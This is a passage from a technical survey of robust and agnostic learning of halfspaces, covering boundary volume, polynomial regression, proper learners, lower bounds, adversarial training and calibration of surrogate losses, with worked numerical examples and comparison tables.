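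For Gaussian and isotropic log-concave inputs, the score w·x of a unit vector w is rarely large, and it rarely falls in any given short interval. The second property, anti-concentration, limits how many points can lie near a hyperplane. Anti-concentration can fail on the hypercube, where a vector with few nonzero weights produces only a few different scores.

These inputs are also much longer than those in the unit ball. A standard Gaussian point in 10,000 dimensions has length about 100. Rescaling such data to length 1 shrinks a radius of 0.1 to 0.001. The 1/γ² in the exponents of the earlier agnostic learners then becomes a million, so learners for Gaussian data need a different approach.

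### Boundary volume

Jane Lange and Arsen Vasilyan, in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, measure robustness without reference to labels. The boundary volume of a classifier f at radius γ is the probability that a random input lies within γ of a point that f classifies differently:

Pr[f(x + u) ≠ f(x) for some u with ‖u‖₂ ≤ γ].

A robust error at x requires either a wrong prediction at x or a different prediction at a nearby point, so the robust error is at most the ordinary error plus the boundary volume.

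For a halfspace through the origin with a unit weight vector w, the boundary volume is the probability that |w·x| ≤ γ. Under the standard Gaussian, w·x is a standard normal variable for every such w, so this probability is about 0.8γ, or 0.08 at γ = 0.1. Adding a constant term moves the hyperplane away from the origin to a region with fewer points. At distance 2, the boundary volume for the same γ falls to about 0.011. For isotropic log-concave inputs, w·x falls in any given interval with probability at most the interval's length, so the boundary volume is at most 2γ.

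A proper learner with low ordinary error therefore also has low robust error at small ℓ2 radius. Let OPT₀ be the lowest ordinary error of any halfspace, which is OPT at radius zero. If the learner's ordinary error is OPT₀ + ε, its robust error at γ = 0.1 is at most OPT₀ + ε + 0.08.

The learned halfspace's robust error is also close to that of the best robust halfspace. Under Gaussian inputs, every halfspace through the origin has the same boundary volume, so the 8 percent of points near the hyperplane add to the best halfspace's robust error too. The learner's robust error exceeds OPT, the lowest robust error among these halfspaces, by at most ε plus the fraction of inputs that the best halfspace misclassifies within γ of its own hyperplane. With clean labels, the excess is at most ε.

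### Why this fails for ℓ∞ perturbations

For a unit vector w, an ℓ∞ adversary with radius γ is as strong as an ℓ2 adversary with radius γ‖w‖₁, and ‖w‖₁ can be as large as √d. If w has 10,000 equal weights, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 is equivalent to an ℓ2 radius of 10. Practically every Gaussian input has a score within 10 standard deviations of zero, so the adversary can change almost every prediction. To keep the boundary volume at 8 percent, γ would have to be 0.001.

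Low ordinary error is also weak evidence of robustness here. Suppose the best halfspace uses only the first coordinate, and a learner returns a w tilted by 0.03 radians towards equal weights on all the others. The two halfspaces disagree on 0.03/π of the inputs, or about 1 percent. But the tilt raises ‖w‖₁ from 1 to about 4, so at γ = 0.1 the boundary volume rises from 8 to 31 percent. A learner for ℓ∞ has to control ‖w‖₁ directly, and the algorithms below do not.

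### Polynomial regression

The standard agnostic learner for these distributions is improper. Adam Kalai, Adam Klivans, Yishay Mansour and Rocco Servedio introduced it, and it has three steps:

1. Expand each input into all products of up to k of its coordinates.
2. Use linear programming to find the polynomial p of degree k with the smallest average |p(x) − y| on the training set.
3. Output sign(p(x) − t), with t between −1 and 1 chosen to minimize the training error.

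To see why this works, suppose t were uniformly random between −1 and 1. If y = 1 and p(x) = 0.4, the prediction is wrong when t exceeds 0.4, which has probability 0.3, or half of |p(x) − y|. The probability of a wrong prediction is always at most half of this distance, so some threshold has training error at most half the average distance. For the best halfspace h, the average of |h(x) − y| is 2·OPT₀. If some polynomial stays within 2ε of h on average, the regression finds a polynomial whose average distance from the labels is at most 2·OPT₀ + 2ε, and the final error is at most OPT₀ + ε, apart from sampling error.

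The polynomial only has to approximate h on average over the inputs. It cannot follow the jump at the hyperplane, but anti-concentration makes inputs near the jump rare. It also grows without limit far from the hyperplane, but light tails make inputs that far away rare. For Gaussian inputs, a degree of order 1/ε² is enough, which gives a running time of d^O(1/ε²). Ignoring constants, for d = 100 and ε = 0.1 the degree is 100 and the polynomial has about 10^59 terms.

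The output is a polynomial threshold function, the sign of a polynomial. The regression guarantee covers its accuracy but does not rule out a large boundary volume. Lange and Vasilyan give the example of the sign of a product of 1/ε² coordinates. With ε = 0.1, the product has 100 factors, and the prediction changes whenever one of them changes sign. At radius 0.01, each coordinate has a 0.8 percent chance of being within 0.01 of zero, so about 55 percent of inputs have at least one such coordinate. A halfspace has a boundary volume of 0.8 percent at the same radius.

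### Making the polynomial classifier robust

The repair uses random noise as a stand-in for the adversary. The noise sensitivity of a classifier at x is the probability that Gaussian noise, with standard deviation 10γ in every coordinate, changes its label. For a halfspace this never exceeds ½, because noise is as likely to push a point away from the hyperplane as towards it. Its average over the inputs is at most 60γ. Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm looks for a polynomial that shares these properties:

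1. **Constrained regression.** It minimizes the average |p(x) − y| over polynomials of degree about log²(1/ε)/ε². One constraint limits how much noise changes p on average, and another limits how often noise changes p a great deal. Both are convex, and a polynomial that approximates the best halfspace satisfies them.
2. **Rounding.** A random threshold gives low error, low noise sensitivity and few highly sensitive points on average, but no single threshold may give all three. By a theorem of Carathéodory, a weighted mixture of four thresholds is enough. The algorithm cuts the space into four slabs perpendicular to a random direction, with probabilities equal to the weights, and uses one threshold in each.
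3. **Correction.** Within each slab, the final classifier estimates the noise sensitivity at x and reverses the label if the estimate exceeds 0.8.

Mixing about 1/ε² random thresholds would also satisfy all three conditions, but so many slabs would add too many new boundaries.

The correction works because nearby points have similar noisy copies. Suppose the noise sensitivity at x is at most 0.1, and let x′ be a point within γ of x. Moving the centre of the noise by at most γ changes the probability of any event by at most 0.05, so a noisy copy of x′ has a different label from x with probability at most 0.15. If x′ has the same label as x, its noise sensitivity is at most 0.15 and the correction keeps its label. If x′ has the opposite label, its noise sensitivity is at least 0.85 and the correction reverses its label. In both cases, x and x′ end up with the same label.

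The theorem covers isotropic log-concave inputs whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. For any ℓ2 radius γ below 1, the learned classifier has ordinary error OPT₀ + O(ε) and boundary volume O(γ + ε), so its robust error is at most OPT₀ + O(γ + ε). The running time and the number of examples are both d^Õ(1/ε²), which matches polynomial regression up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

The theorem also requires ε ≥ d^(−1/7), so ε = 0.1 needs at least 10 million dimensions. Predictions are slow as well, because the correction uses one set of noise samples large enough to work for every input, and the size of that set is also of the form d^Õ(1/ε²).

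In return, users can check the classifier's robustness at individual points. If x is away from the edges of the slabs, low noise sensitivity at x proves that no point within γ of x receives a different label. This check could work even for a classifier trained by an untrusted service, though it would not verify accuracy. Lange and Vasilyan show that the check can be deterministic if P = BPP, a standard conjecture that randomness is unnecessary for polynomial-time algorithms.

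### Proper learners for Gaussian inputs

A proper learner outputs a halfspace, so its output needs no repair. *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gave the first proper learner with a running time comparable to that of polynomial regression. The learner fits a polynomial P but uses it only to find a low-dimensional space of relevant directions. Since the gradient ∇P(x) gives the direction in which P changes fastest at x, the learner averages the matrix ∇P(x)∇P(x)ᵀ over the inputs and takes the space spanned by the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. It then searches through the halfspaces whose weight vector w lies in this space and keeps the most accurate one.

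The 2021 algorithm fits P by least squares, which requires degree 1/ε⁴, and its running time is d^O(1/ε⁴) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶). In May 2026 Sergei Tikhonov and Arsen Vasilyan reduced this to

d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5)

in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*. They replaced the squared loss with the logistic loss, which grows only linearly, and added a penalty that discourages P from varying in many directions. A degree of order 1/ε² is then enough. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the degree falls from 10,000 to 100. When ε is at least 1/log d, the total running time matches that of polynomial regression.

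This result makes the repair largely unnecessary for Gaussian inputs, because the halfspace has boundary volume at most 0.8γ, with no added ε and no minimum dimension. The repaired polynomial is still useful for other log-concave distributions, for which Lange and Vasilyan knew of no proper learner that reaches OPT₀ + ε in time less than exponential in d.

### Constant-factor approximation

To get a running time polynomial in both d and 1/ε, researchers accept an approximation ratio above 1. Pranjal Awasthi, Maria Florina Balcan and Philip Long gave a proper learner with error O(OPT₀) + ε for halfspaces through the origin and isotropic log-concave inputs. Gradient methods also work under similar assumptions. For Gaussian inputs, Daniely gave an improper learner in 2015 with error (1 + μ)·OPT₀ + ε for any constant μ > 0, and the 2021 paper gave a proper one for halfspaces through the origin.

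Results for halfspaces with a constant term came later. For log-concave inputs, the best polynomial-time error guarantee had been about √OPT₀, which is 10 percent when OPT₀ is 1 percent. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026), in *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners*, reduced it to OPT₀ times logarithmic factors. They also achieved a constant multiple of OPT₀ in time poly(d)·2^polylog(1/ε), which is slightly more than polynomial in 1/ε.

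Their algorithm uses boosting, which combines many classifiers that are each only slightly better than guessing. Boosting reweights the examples, so the inputs may no longer follow a log-concave distribution. The algorithm therefore divides the space into convex regions and fits a low-degree polynomial in each. In most regions, the reweighted inputs still have nearly the same averages and low-degree moments as the original inputs. The combined classifier is not a halfspace, and the paper does not bound its boundary volume.

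The table compares the guarantees. In the last column, γ is an ℓ2 radius.

| Learner | Inputs | Ordinary error | Time | Boundary volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial regression | Gaussian | OPT₀ + ε | d^O(1/ε²) | No guarantee |
| Lange and Vasilyan | Isotropic log-concave, light tails | OPT₀ + O(ε) | d^Õ(1/ε²) | O(γ + ε) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2021 | Gaussian | OPT₀ + ε | d^O(1/ε⁴) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶) | At most 0.8γ |
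| Tikhonov and Vasilyan | Gaussian | OPT₀ + ε | d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5) | At most 0.8γ |
| Awasthi, Balcan and Long (through the origin) | Isotropic log-concave | O(OPT₀) + ε | poly(d/ε) | At most 2γ |
| Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma | Log-concave | Õ(OPT₀) + ε | poly(d/ε) | No guarantee |

### Lower bounds that do not use ETH

For error OPT₀ + ε, the exponent 1/ε² seems necessary even for Gaussian inputs. *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) supports this with an unconditional lower bound for statistical query (SQ) algorithms. Such an algorithm must either make 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or ask for an average so precise that estimating it would take about d^Ω(1/ε²) examples. Polynomial regression fits the SQ model, so it is optimal among SQ algorithms up to the constant in the exponent.

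For algorithms outside the SQ model, the evidence comes from learning with errors (LWE). Before 2023 the best such lower bound was d^Ω(log(1/ε)), which Adam Klivans and Pravesh Kothari derived from the hardness of learning sparse parities with noise. The 2023 result of Diakonikolas and colleagues replaced the logarithm with nearly the full power. For ε at most 1/(log d)^(½+c), the running time must be at least

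d^Ω(1/(ε√(log d))^a) for every constant a < 2,

until ε becomes so small that a search exponential in d is faster.

The striped labels described earlier illustrate the role of ε. If a halfspace's boundary lies at the edge between two stripes near the origin, neighbouring stripes on each side nearly cancel, leaving about half the probability of one stripe. For stripes of width 0.1, the halfspace is wrong on about 48 percent of the inputs, compared with 50 percent if the labels were coin flips. A learner with ε = 0.01 could distinguish the two cases. Narrower stripes shrink the difference and require a smaller ε. For halfspaces through the origin, Huang and Juba compute this advantage with a Fourier series.

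The lower bounds also apply to robust learning when γ is at most of order ε. OPT exceeds OPT₀ by at most the boundary volume, which is about 0.8γ. A learner with robust error OPT + ε therefore has ordinary error at most OPT₀ + ε + 0.8γ.

The refutation of ETH affects none of these results. The LWE bound assumes that, for any constant c > 0, no algorithm solves LWE in dimension n in time 2^(n^(1−c)). The methods behind the refutation may speed up some versions of LWE, but not enough to contradict this assumption. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote as an exposition with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derives an attack on a structured version with binary secrets and small errors. The attack takes time 2^O(N/√(log N)), where N is the size of an encoding of the problem and is at least of order n. For large n,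 this bound is greater than 2^(n^0.99).

### Competing with a randomly perturbed benchmark

Smoothed agnostic learning, mentioned earlier for its link to margins, also allows weaker assumptions on the inputs. Its benchmark is

OPT_σ = the minimum over halfspaces h of Pr[h(x + σz) ≠ y],

where z is standard Gaussian noise. Setting σ = 0 gives back agnostic learning. For a single halfspace, the algorithm in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* takes time d^poly(1/(σε)). It requires light tails but not anti-concentration, so it also works for discrete distributions of the kind used in hardness proofs.

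The algorithm is again polynomial regression, but the proof swaps the roles of input and noise. For a fixed x, h(x + σz) is a function of the Gaussian variable z, so approximation results for Gaussian inputs apply even if x is not Gaussian. The proof uses these approximations to construct, for each z, a polynomial in x, with high accuracy on average over x and z. Regression on unperturbed examples must then do at least as well as these polynomials.

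Anti-concentration determines how much easier the benchmark has become. Under standard Gaussian inputs, noise with σ = 0.1 flips the label that a halfspace through the origin gives to about 3.2 percent of points, so OPT_σ is at most OPT₀ + 0.032. If the inputs are light-tailed and anti-concentrated, choosing σ of order ε recovers ordinary agnostic learning in time d^poly(1/ε).

For data in the unit ball, a margin γ can replace anti-concentration, because OPT_σ is at most OPT + ε when σ is about γ/√(log(1/ε)). The guarantee for the learner's output still covers only unperturbed points.

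*Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, by Yiwen Kou and Raghu Meka, gives a hypercube version that flips each coordinate with probability σ. It also assumes inputs with light tails, and its running time has the same form. Random flips are much weaker than adversarial ones. For the majority vote of 10,000 coordinates under the uniform distribution, flipping a random 1 percent of the coordinates changes the vote on about 6 percent of inputs. An adversary who chooses which 100 coordinates to flip can shift the sum by 200, or two standard deviations, and change the vote on about 95 percent of inputs.

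### Corrupted training data on the hypercube

*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, November 2025) gives the first algorithm that agnostically learns halfspaces on uniform hypercube inputs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. The algorithm also tolerates contamination, or "nasty noise", in which an adversary inspects the clean training set and replaces any fraction η of the examples, including their inputs. The test inputs stay clean, so the result does not address test-time perturbations.

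It relies on a structural fact about halfspaces on the hypercube: after a limited number of large weights, either the rest hardly matter or their combined contribution behaves like a Gaussian variable. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates the average of y·xᵢ for every coordinate and selects the coordinates with the largest absolute values, which tend to have the largest weights.
2. It fits the large weights, treating the contribution of the other coordinates as Gaussian noise. This step has few unknowns, so it can use a sample so small that it probably contains no corrupted examples.
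3. It fits the remaining weights by minimizing a hinge loss, after removing outliers if the inputs may be corrupted.
4. It also uses linear programming to look for a halfspace on the selected coordinates alone, then keeps the candidate with the lowest error on fresh data.

With label noise only, the error is of order OPT₀^(1/25) + ε. Ignoring constants, an error of 10 percent requires OPT₀ to be below 10^(−25), so the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice. The advance is in the running time, which was poly(d)·2^poly(1/ε) for the earlier algorithm with an error of this form. With contamination, the error is η raised to some constant power, plus ε.

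*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) gives an algorithm that achieves a much better error under contamination, η + ε, when the inputs are Gaussian or uniform on the hypercube. For classes with low noise sensitivity, such as halfspaces, the algorithm's running time nearly matches the best for agnostic learning, which is not polynomial in 1/ε.

The 2025 hypercube learner outputs a halfspace, but on the hypercube this does not guarantee robustness at small ℓ2 radius. For example, the halfspaces with weights (1, 0, …, 0) and (1, 0.99, 0, …, 0) give the same label to every point with coordinates ±1. All of these points have margin 1 under the first halfspace, but half of them have margin 0.007 under the second. An adversary who can move points off the hypercube by 0.01 can therefore change half of the second halfspace's predictions.

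## Adversarial training and convex surrogate losses on halfspaces

Engineers usually make classifiers robust by adversarial training. The learner finds the worst allowed perturbation of each training example for its current classifier, takes a gradient step on the perturbed examples, and repeats. For neural networks, finding the worst perturbation is hard, and practitioners only approximate it. For halfspaces, the margin identity gives the worst perturbation exactly, so researchers can prove what adversarial training achieves.

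### One update in ℓ∞

Let φ be a decreasing loss, such as the logistic loss φ(s) = ln(1 + e^(−s)). The worst perturbation is the one that lowers the signed score most, so the loss on the perturbed example is

φ(y(w·x) − γ‖w‖q).

If φ is convex, the worst-case loss is a convex function of w. The learner can treat the perturbation as fixed when it computes the gradient. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) uses Danskin's theorem to show that this still gives a valid gradient of the worst-case loss.

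Take w = (2, 1), x = (1, 0.1) and y = +1, with an ℓ∞ adversary of radius 0.2. The adversary subtracts 0.2 from each coordinate because both weights are positive, so the learner trains on (0.8, −0.1). The score w·x falls from 2.1 to 1.5. For the logistic loss, a gradient step of size 1 adds 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 0.182, times the perturbed example to w. The table compares this step with an ordinary one and with a step that penalizes the ℓ1 norm of w.

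| Training loss | w after one step |
|---|---|
| Logistic | (2.109, 1.011) |
| Logistic + 0.036‖w‖₁ | (2.073, 0.975) |
| Adversarial logistic | (2.146, 0.982) |

Ordinary training raises the second weight because the second feature agrees with the label, but adversarial training lowers it because the adversary can reverse the sign of a feature of size 0.1.

The penalty, with a coefficient of 0.036, also lowers the second weight, and by about as much as the adversary does in this step (0.182 × 0.2). The adversary's effect shrinks as the score grows. At w = (20, 10) it is about 0.00000006, while the penalty still subtracts 0.036 from each weight. Adversarial training therefore lets w grow to sizes that the penalty prevents.

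For the exponential loss, e^(−s), Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) show in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that adversarial training and dual-norm regularization coincide only when the perturbation radius γ exceeds γ*, the largest margin that any halfspace achieves on the whole training set. In that case, the adversarial loss has a unique minimizer, which also minimizes the ordinary loss plus some multiple of the dual norm of w. If γ is below γ*, the adversarial loss approaches zero as w grows and has no finite minimizer.

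### Speed on separable data

When γ is below γ*, the linear and cone programs described earlier find a robust halfspace. Gradient descent also finds one, and adversarial training makes it much faster.

The Perceptron version has a short proof. Suppose all inputs have ℓ2 length at most 1. Whenever an example has margin γ or less, the learner adds yx − γw/‖w‖₂ to w. Let w* be a unit vector with margin γ*. Each update raises w·w* by at least γ* − γ and raises the squared length of w by at most (1+γ)². After T updates, w·w* is at least T(γ* − γ), while the length of w is at most √T·(1+γ). Since w·w* cannot exceed the length of w,

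T ≤ ((1+γ)/(γ*−γ))².

For γ* = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, the learner makes at most 121 updates and ends with a margin of at least 0.1 on every example. The ordinary Perceptron makes at most 25 updates, but the boundary of its halfspace may be arbitrarily close to the data.

For the logistic loss, Charles and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss after t steps of adversarial training is of order (ln t)²/(t(γ*−γ)²), and that the number of steps needed to reach margin γ is polynomial in 1/(γ*−γ) and the number of examples. Ordinary gradient descent can take exponentially longer. In their example, the only input is (1, 0), with label +1, and training starts from weights (0, c). Ordinary gradient descent never changes the second weight, because the second feature is zero, and the first weight grows only like ln t. With c = 10 and a step size of 1, ordinary gradient descent takes about 930 million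 steps to reach margin 0.9, while adversarial training at γ = 0.9 takes 13 because it shrinks the second weight directly.

The gradient steps matter as much as the perturbed examples. Charles and colleagues also consider a learner that stores all past adversarial examples and, in each round, picks any halfspace that fits them and the original data. In the worst case, this learner needs exponentially many rounds in the dimension to reach a fixed margin, even with two training points, because high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are far apart, and the adversarial examples for one bad halfspace may not rule out the next.

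### Which halfspace training reaches

For ℓ2 perturbations with a fixed radius γ below γ*, the direction of w converges to the halfspace with the largest ℓ2 margin, as it does under ordinary gradient descent. Li and colleagues show that adversarial training can converge faster because the length of w grows like ln t/(γ*−γ), while its component perpendicular to the limit stays bounded. If training lasts T steps and γ is within about 1/√T of γ*, the direction comes within ε of the limit after about 1/ε² steps, compared with about e^(1/ε) for ordinary training. For ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, that is 400 steps instead of 500 million. But choosing such a radius requires knowing γ* almost exactly.

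For other norms the limit depends on γ. The direction converges to the halfspace with the largest ℓ2 margin on an enlarged data set, in which the adversary's ball replaces each point. In the three-example data set from the section on linear programs, this can be computed by hand for an ℓ∞ adversary:

| Training radius γ | Limit of w, up to scale | Its ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 1.67 |
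| 0.2 | (1, 2.25) | 1.69 |
| 0.5 up to 1.75 | (1, 3) | 1.75 |

The last row shows the halfspace with the largest ℓ∞ margin. In general, adversarial training is guaranteed to approach that halfspace only as γ approaches γ*.

Li and colleagues needed very small steps for these proofs. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proved that for ℓ∞ perturbations the direction converges to the same limit with any constant step size. The error in direction after t steps is of order ln ln t/ln t, and a two-point example shows that this rate is tight. This ratio falls only from 0.19 after a million steps to 0.15 after a billion.

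The loss can be much worse than one would expect from the direction. For ordinary logistic regression on separable data, a well-chosen large step size reduces the loss to about 1/T² after T steps. Feng and Paudice show that no such uniform rate exists against an ℓ∞ adversary. For every radius γ below 2 and every T above 64/γ, they construct a one-example data set on which the loss after T steps is above a constant that depends only on γ, whatever the step size.

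The example has one strong feature, equal to 2, and 16T⁴ weak ones, each equal to 1/(4T²). For γ = 0.5 and T = 200, there are about 26 billion weak features of size 1/160,000. The first step, of size η, gives every weak feature a small positive weight. These weights sum to 80,000η, so the adversary can lower the score by about 40,000η, while the strong feature raises it by only 2η. Later steps push the weak weights back toward zero but overshoot it, and the loss keeps rising again however long training continues. A smaller η reduces the oscillation but slows the strong weight's growth equally.

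On any single data set, the loss still falls roughly as 1/t, with a constant that depends on the data. The example has a robust ℓ2 margin of 2 − γ, so a large margin does not guarantee fast training against an ℓ∞ adversary. But the construction uses far more features than any real data set, and a linear program would solve it quickly.

### Arbitrary label noise

In *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, Zou, Frei and Gu (2021) gave the first guarantees for adversarial training when some labels are wrong. They assume nothing about the labels, only that the inputs satisfy two conditions. When the inputs are projected onto any plane through the origin, their density must be bounded everywhere and stay above a positive constant near the origin. Isotropic log-concave distributions satisfy both conditions.

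With the logistic loss, adversarial training reaches robust error of order √OPT for ℓ2 perturbations, up to logarithmic factors. If OPT is 1 percent, the guaranteed robust error is about 10 percent, ignoring constants.

The proof bounds the adversarial loss of the best halfspace and uses the fact that gradient descent does nearly as well on a convex loss. Let v be the best robust halfspace, scaled to dual norm 1, and consider the weight vector ρv for some large ρ. For any small κ, the inputs fall into three groups:

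- On a fraction OPT, v makes a robust error. If inputs have norm at most 1, each of these costs at most ln 2 + ρ.
- On a fraction of order γ + κ, v is robustly right, but the hyperplane is within γ + κ. Each of these costs at most ln 2.
- The remaining inputs cost at most ln(1 + e^(−ρκ)) each.

With ρ = ln(1/OPT)/κ, the third group contributes at most OPT to the loss, and the sum is of order OPT/κ + κ + γ, up to logarithms. The radius γ is at most of order OPT, because a fraction of inputs proportional to γ lies within γ of any hyperplane through the origin and counts as robust errors. Choosing κ = √OPT balances the first two terms and makes the sum of order √OPT, up to logarithms. The loss is at least ln 2 on every robust error, so the learner's robust error is also of this order.

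For ℓ2, assuming that inputs have norm at most 1 means that their average variance per direction is at most 1/d in d dimensions, so the density bound cannot stay constant as d grows. Light tails seem to be enough for the argument instead, since they limit how far the mislabeled inputs can lie from the hyperplane, but they would add another logarithmic factor.

For ℓ∞ the unit-norm assumption causes no such conflict, but the second group can be larger by a factor of √d, because v now has ℓ1 norm 1 and may have ℓ2 length as small as 1/√d. The guarantee becomes

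d^(1/4)·√OPT + √d·OPT,

again up to logarithms. With 10,000 features the two factors are 10 and 100, so OPT must be below about 0.13 percent for the guarantee to beat a coin flip.

### A bounded loss

The √OPT comes from the first group, where a few mislabeled points far from the hyperplane can be very costly. Zou and colleagues therefore also analyze a loss that never exceeds 2. With s = y(w·x)/‖w‖q − γ, it equals

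e^(−s/γ) for s > 0, and 2 − e^(s/γ) for s ≤ 0.

The slope is greatest at s = 0 and falls off quickly on both sides, so distant mislabeled points barely affect the gradient. Because the loss is not convex, the proof uses the distance from w to the best robust halfspace w* instead of loss values. While the angle between w and w* is large, each gradient step reduces this distance on average, so at least one halfspace along the way has a small angle to w*.

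For ℓ2 perturbations, the robust error is of order OPT, provided that γ is below a constant and w* has ordinary error at most of order γ. Under these conditions OPT is of order γ, the perturbation radius, so the robust error is too. For log-concave inputs, the proper learner of Awasthi, Balcan and Long from the previous section already achieves this, since its robust error exceeds its ordinary error by at most 2γ. The new result is that a form of adversarial training also achieves it.

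For ℓ∞ the error is at most of order d^(1/4)·OPT. The extra factor disappears if w* spreads its weight evenly over all features and is largest if w* uses only one. The bound assumes that γ is at most of order d^(−3/4) and that the ordinary error of w* is at most of order γ/d. These conditions are severe. For 10,000 features, ignoring constants, γ can be at most 0.001 and w* can make at most one error in 10 million.

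### The factor 1/γ

Convex losses do worse without the density assumptions. Zou and colleagues show that if all inputs, including those with wrong labels, lie at least γ₀ from the best halfspace's boundary, adversarial training at radius (1−ν)γ₀ reaches robust error of order OPT/(νγ₀), up to logarithmic factors.

A small example shows that no convex decreasing loss can avoid a factor of this kind. Suppose 49.7 percent of the inputs are at (0.01, 0) and 49.7 percent at (0, 0.01), all with label +1. The remaining 0.6 percent are at (1, 0), with the wrong label −1. The halfspace with normal vector (1, 1) has margin 0.007 on both large groups and errs only on the 0.6 percent.

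When the first weight w₁ is zero, the first large group and the mislabeled points have the same score. Raising w₁ above zero adds 0.01w₁ to the score of the first group and subtracts w₁ from that of the mislabeled points. The average score over these two groups falls, because 0.497 × 0.01 is less than 0.006, so by convexity the average loss rises. The adversary strengthens this effect, since a larger w₁ also increases the norm of w. Every minimizer therefore has w₁ ≤ 0 and misclassifies the first large group, which gives an error 83 times the best possible. Reversing the sign of w does not help, because the reversed halfspace is likely to misclassify the second large group.

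### Calibration

These examples depend on where the inputs lie. Other research studies whether a surrogate loss has the right minimum at a single input. A surrogate is calibrated if, for every input x and every probability that x's label is positive, the probability of a robust error at x is close to its minimum whenever the expected surrogate loss at x is close to its own.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss is calibrated for halfspaces with weight vectors of length 1 and ℓ2 perturbations. Convex losses fail when the two labels are equally likely. If the score s = w·x lies between −γ and γ, the adversary can cause an error under either label, so the robust loss is 1. If s lies outside this range, only one of the labels leads to an error, so the expected loss is ½. A calibrated surrogate φ must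 therefore favor scores outside this range, but the expected surrogate loss is the average of φ(s) and φ(−s), which is lowest at s = 0 when φ is convex.

The table shows expected losses for γ = 0.5 and equally likely labels. The hinge and logistic columns use the adversarial versions, φ(s − γ). The ramp loss is min(1, max(0, (1.6 − s)/2)).

| Score | Robust loss | Hinge | Logistic | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
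| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.7 |

The hinge loss is the same for all three scores, and the logistic loss is lowest for the worst one. The ramp loss is lowest for 0.8 because the clipping limits the penalty for being wrong. Bao and colleagues prove that the ramp loss is calibrated when the shift, here 0.6, lies between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) also conclude that no convex loss is calibrated in the adversarial setting, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for calibration.

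Convex losses can be calibrated if P, the probability of a positive label, is never close to ½. Bao and colleagues show that the hinge loss is calibrated under Massart noise with any rate below ½. The expected logistic loss is smallest at the score ln(P/(1−P)), so the logistic loss is calibrated if this score always lies outside the range from −γ to γ. At γ = 0.1, a noise rate below 47.5 percent is enough.

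### Calibrated losses can still fail

Calibration treats each input separately, as if the learner could choose a new w for every x, but a halfspace has to use the same w for all inputs. In the two-group data set on which the leaky ReLU loss failed under Massart noise, 80 percent of the inputs are at (0.1, 0.99) and the rest are at (0.1, −0.2). The hinge loss max(0, 1 − s) is calibrated at this noise level, but its minimizer among unit vectors, (0.13, 0.99), misclassifies the smaller group. At γ = 0.05 this minimizer has a robust error of 18 percent, while (1, 0) has 2 percent.

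A learner needs consistency, which means that minimizing the average surrogate loss over all halfspaces should bring the robust error down to OPT. The original version of Bao and colleagues' paper stated that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) disproved this in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, and a corrigendum withdrew the statement. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues showed that without assumptions on the distribution, no continuous loss of the signed score, convex or not, is consistent for halfspaces with weight vectors of length 1.

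They also ran two simulations with ten million points each. In the first, inputs are uniform on a circle, a quarter of them have noisy labels, and γ is 0.71. In the second, every point lies 0.109 from a perfect halfspace and γ is 0.1.

| Loss | Calibrated | Robust error, circle | Robust error, separable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | No | 52.6% | 7.0% |
| Logistic | No | 52.6% | 7.6% |
| Ramp | Yes | 52.6% | 7.8% |
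| Best halfspace | – | 50.0% | 0% |

The calibrated ramp loss does no better than the other two. A narrower ramp reaches zero error on the separable data. Awasthi and colleagues prove that calibrated losses are consistent if some halfspace has zero robust error and the surrogate loss attains its lowest possible value within the class.

The failures on separable data come partly from fixing the length of w. If w can grow, the adversarial hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + γ‖w‖₂) reaches zero at w = (112, 0), and any w with zero loss is perfectly robust. This is why adversarial training succeeds on separable data even though its loss is not calibrated.

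In 2022 Pranjal Awasthi, Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong introduced H-consistency bounds, which measure the effect of using a single w for all inputs. These bounds limit the excess robust error by a function of the excess surrogate loss plus a "minimizability gap". The gap is the lowest average surrogate loss of any single halfspace minus the lowest average loss if each input could have its own halfspace. In the two-group example, these losses are 0.234 and 0.168, so the gap is 0.066. Training cannot reduce the gap, because it depends only on the data, the loss and the hypothesis class.

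### What a better loss could achieve

The NP-hardness results limit what any surrogate loss can guarantee. A learner can minimize a convex loss efficiently, so if coming within a polynomially small distance of the minimum always gave robust error close to OPT, adversarial training would be an efficient proper agnostic learner, which cannot exist unless NP = RP. A non-convex loss with the same guarantee would have to be hard to minimize. Positive results therefore need an assumption such as log-concave inputs or milder noise. Under random noise, the convex tilted loss of Montasser and colleagues works with some slack in the radius.

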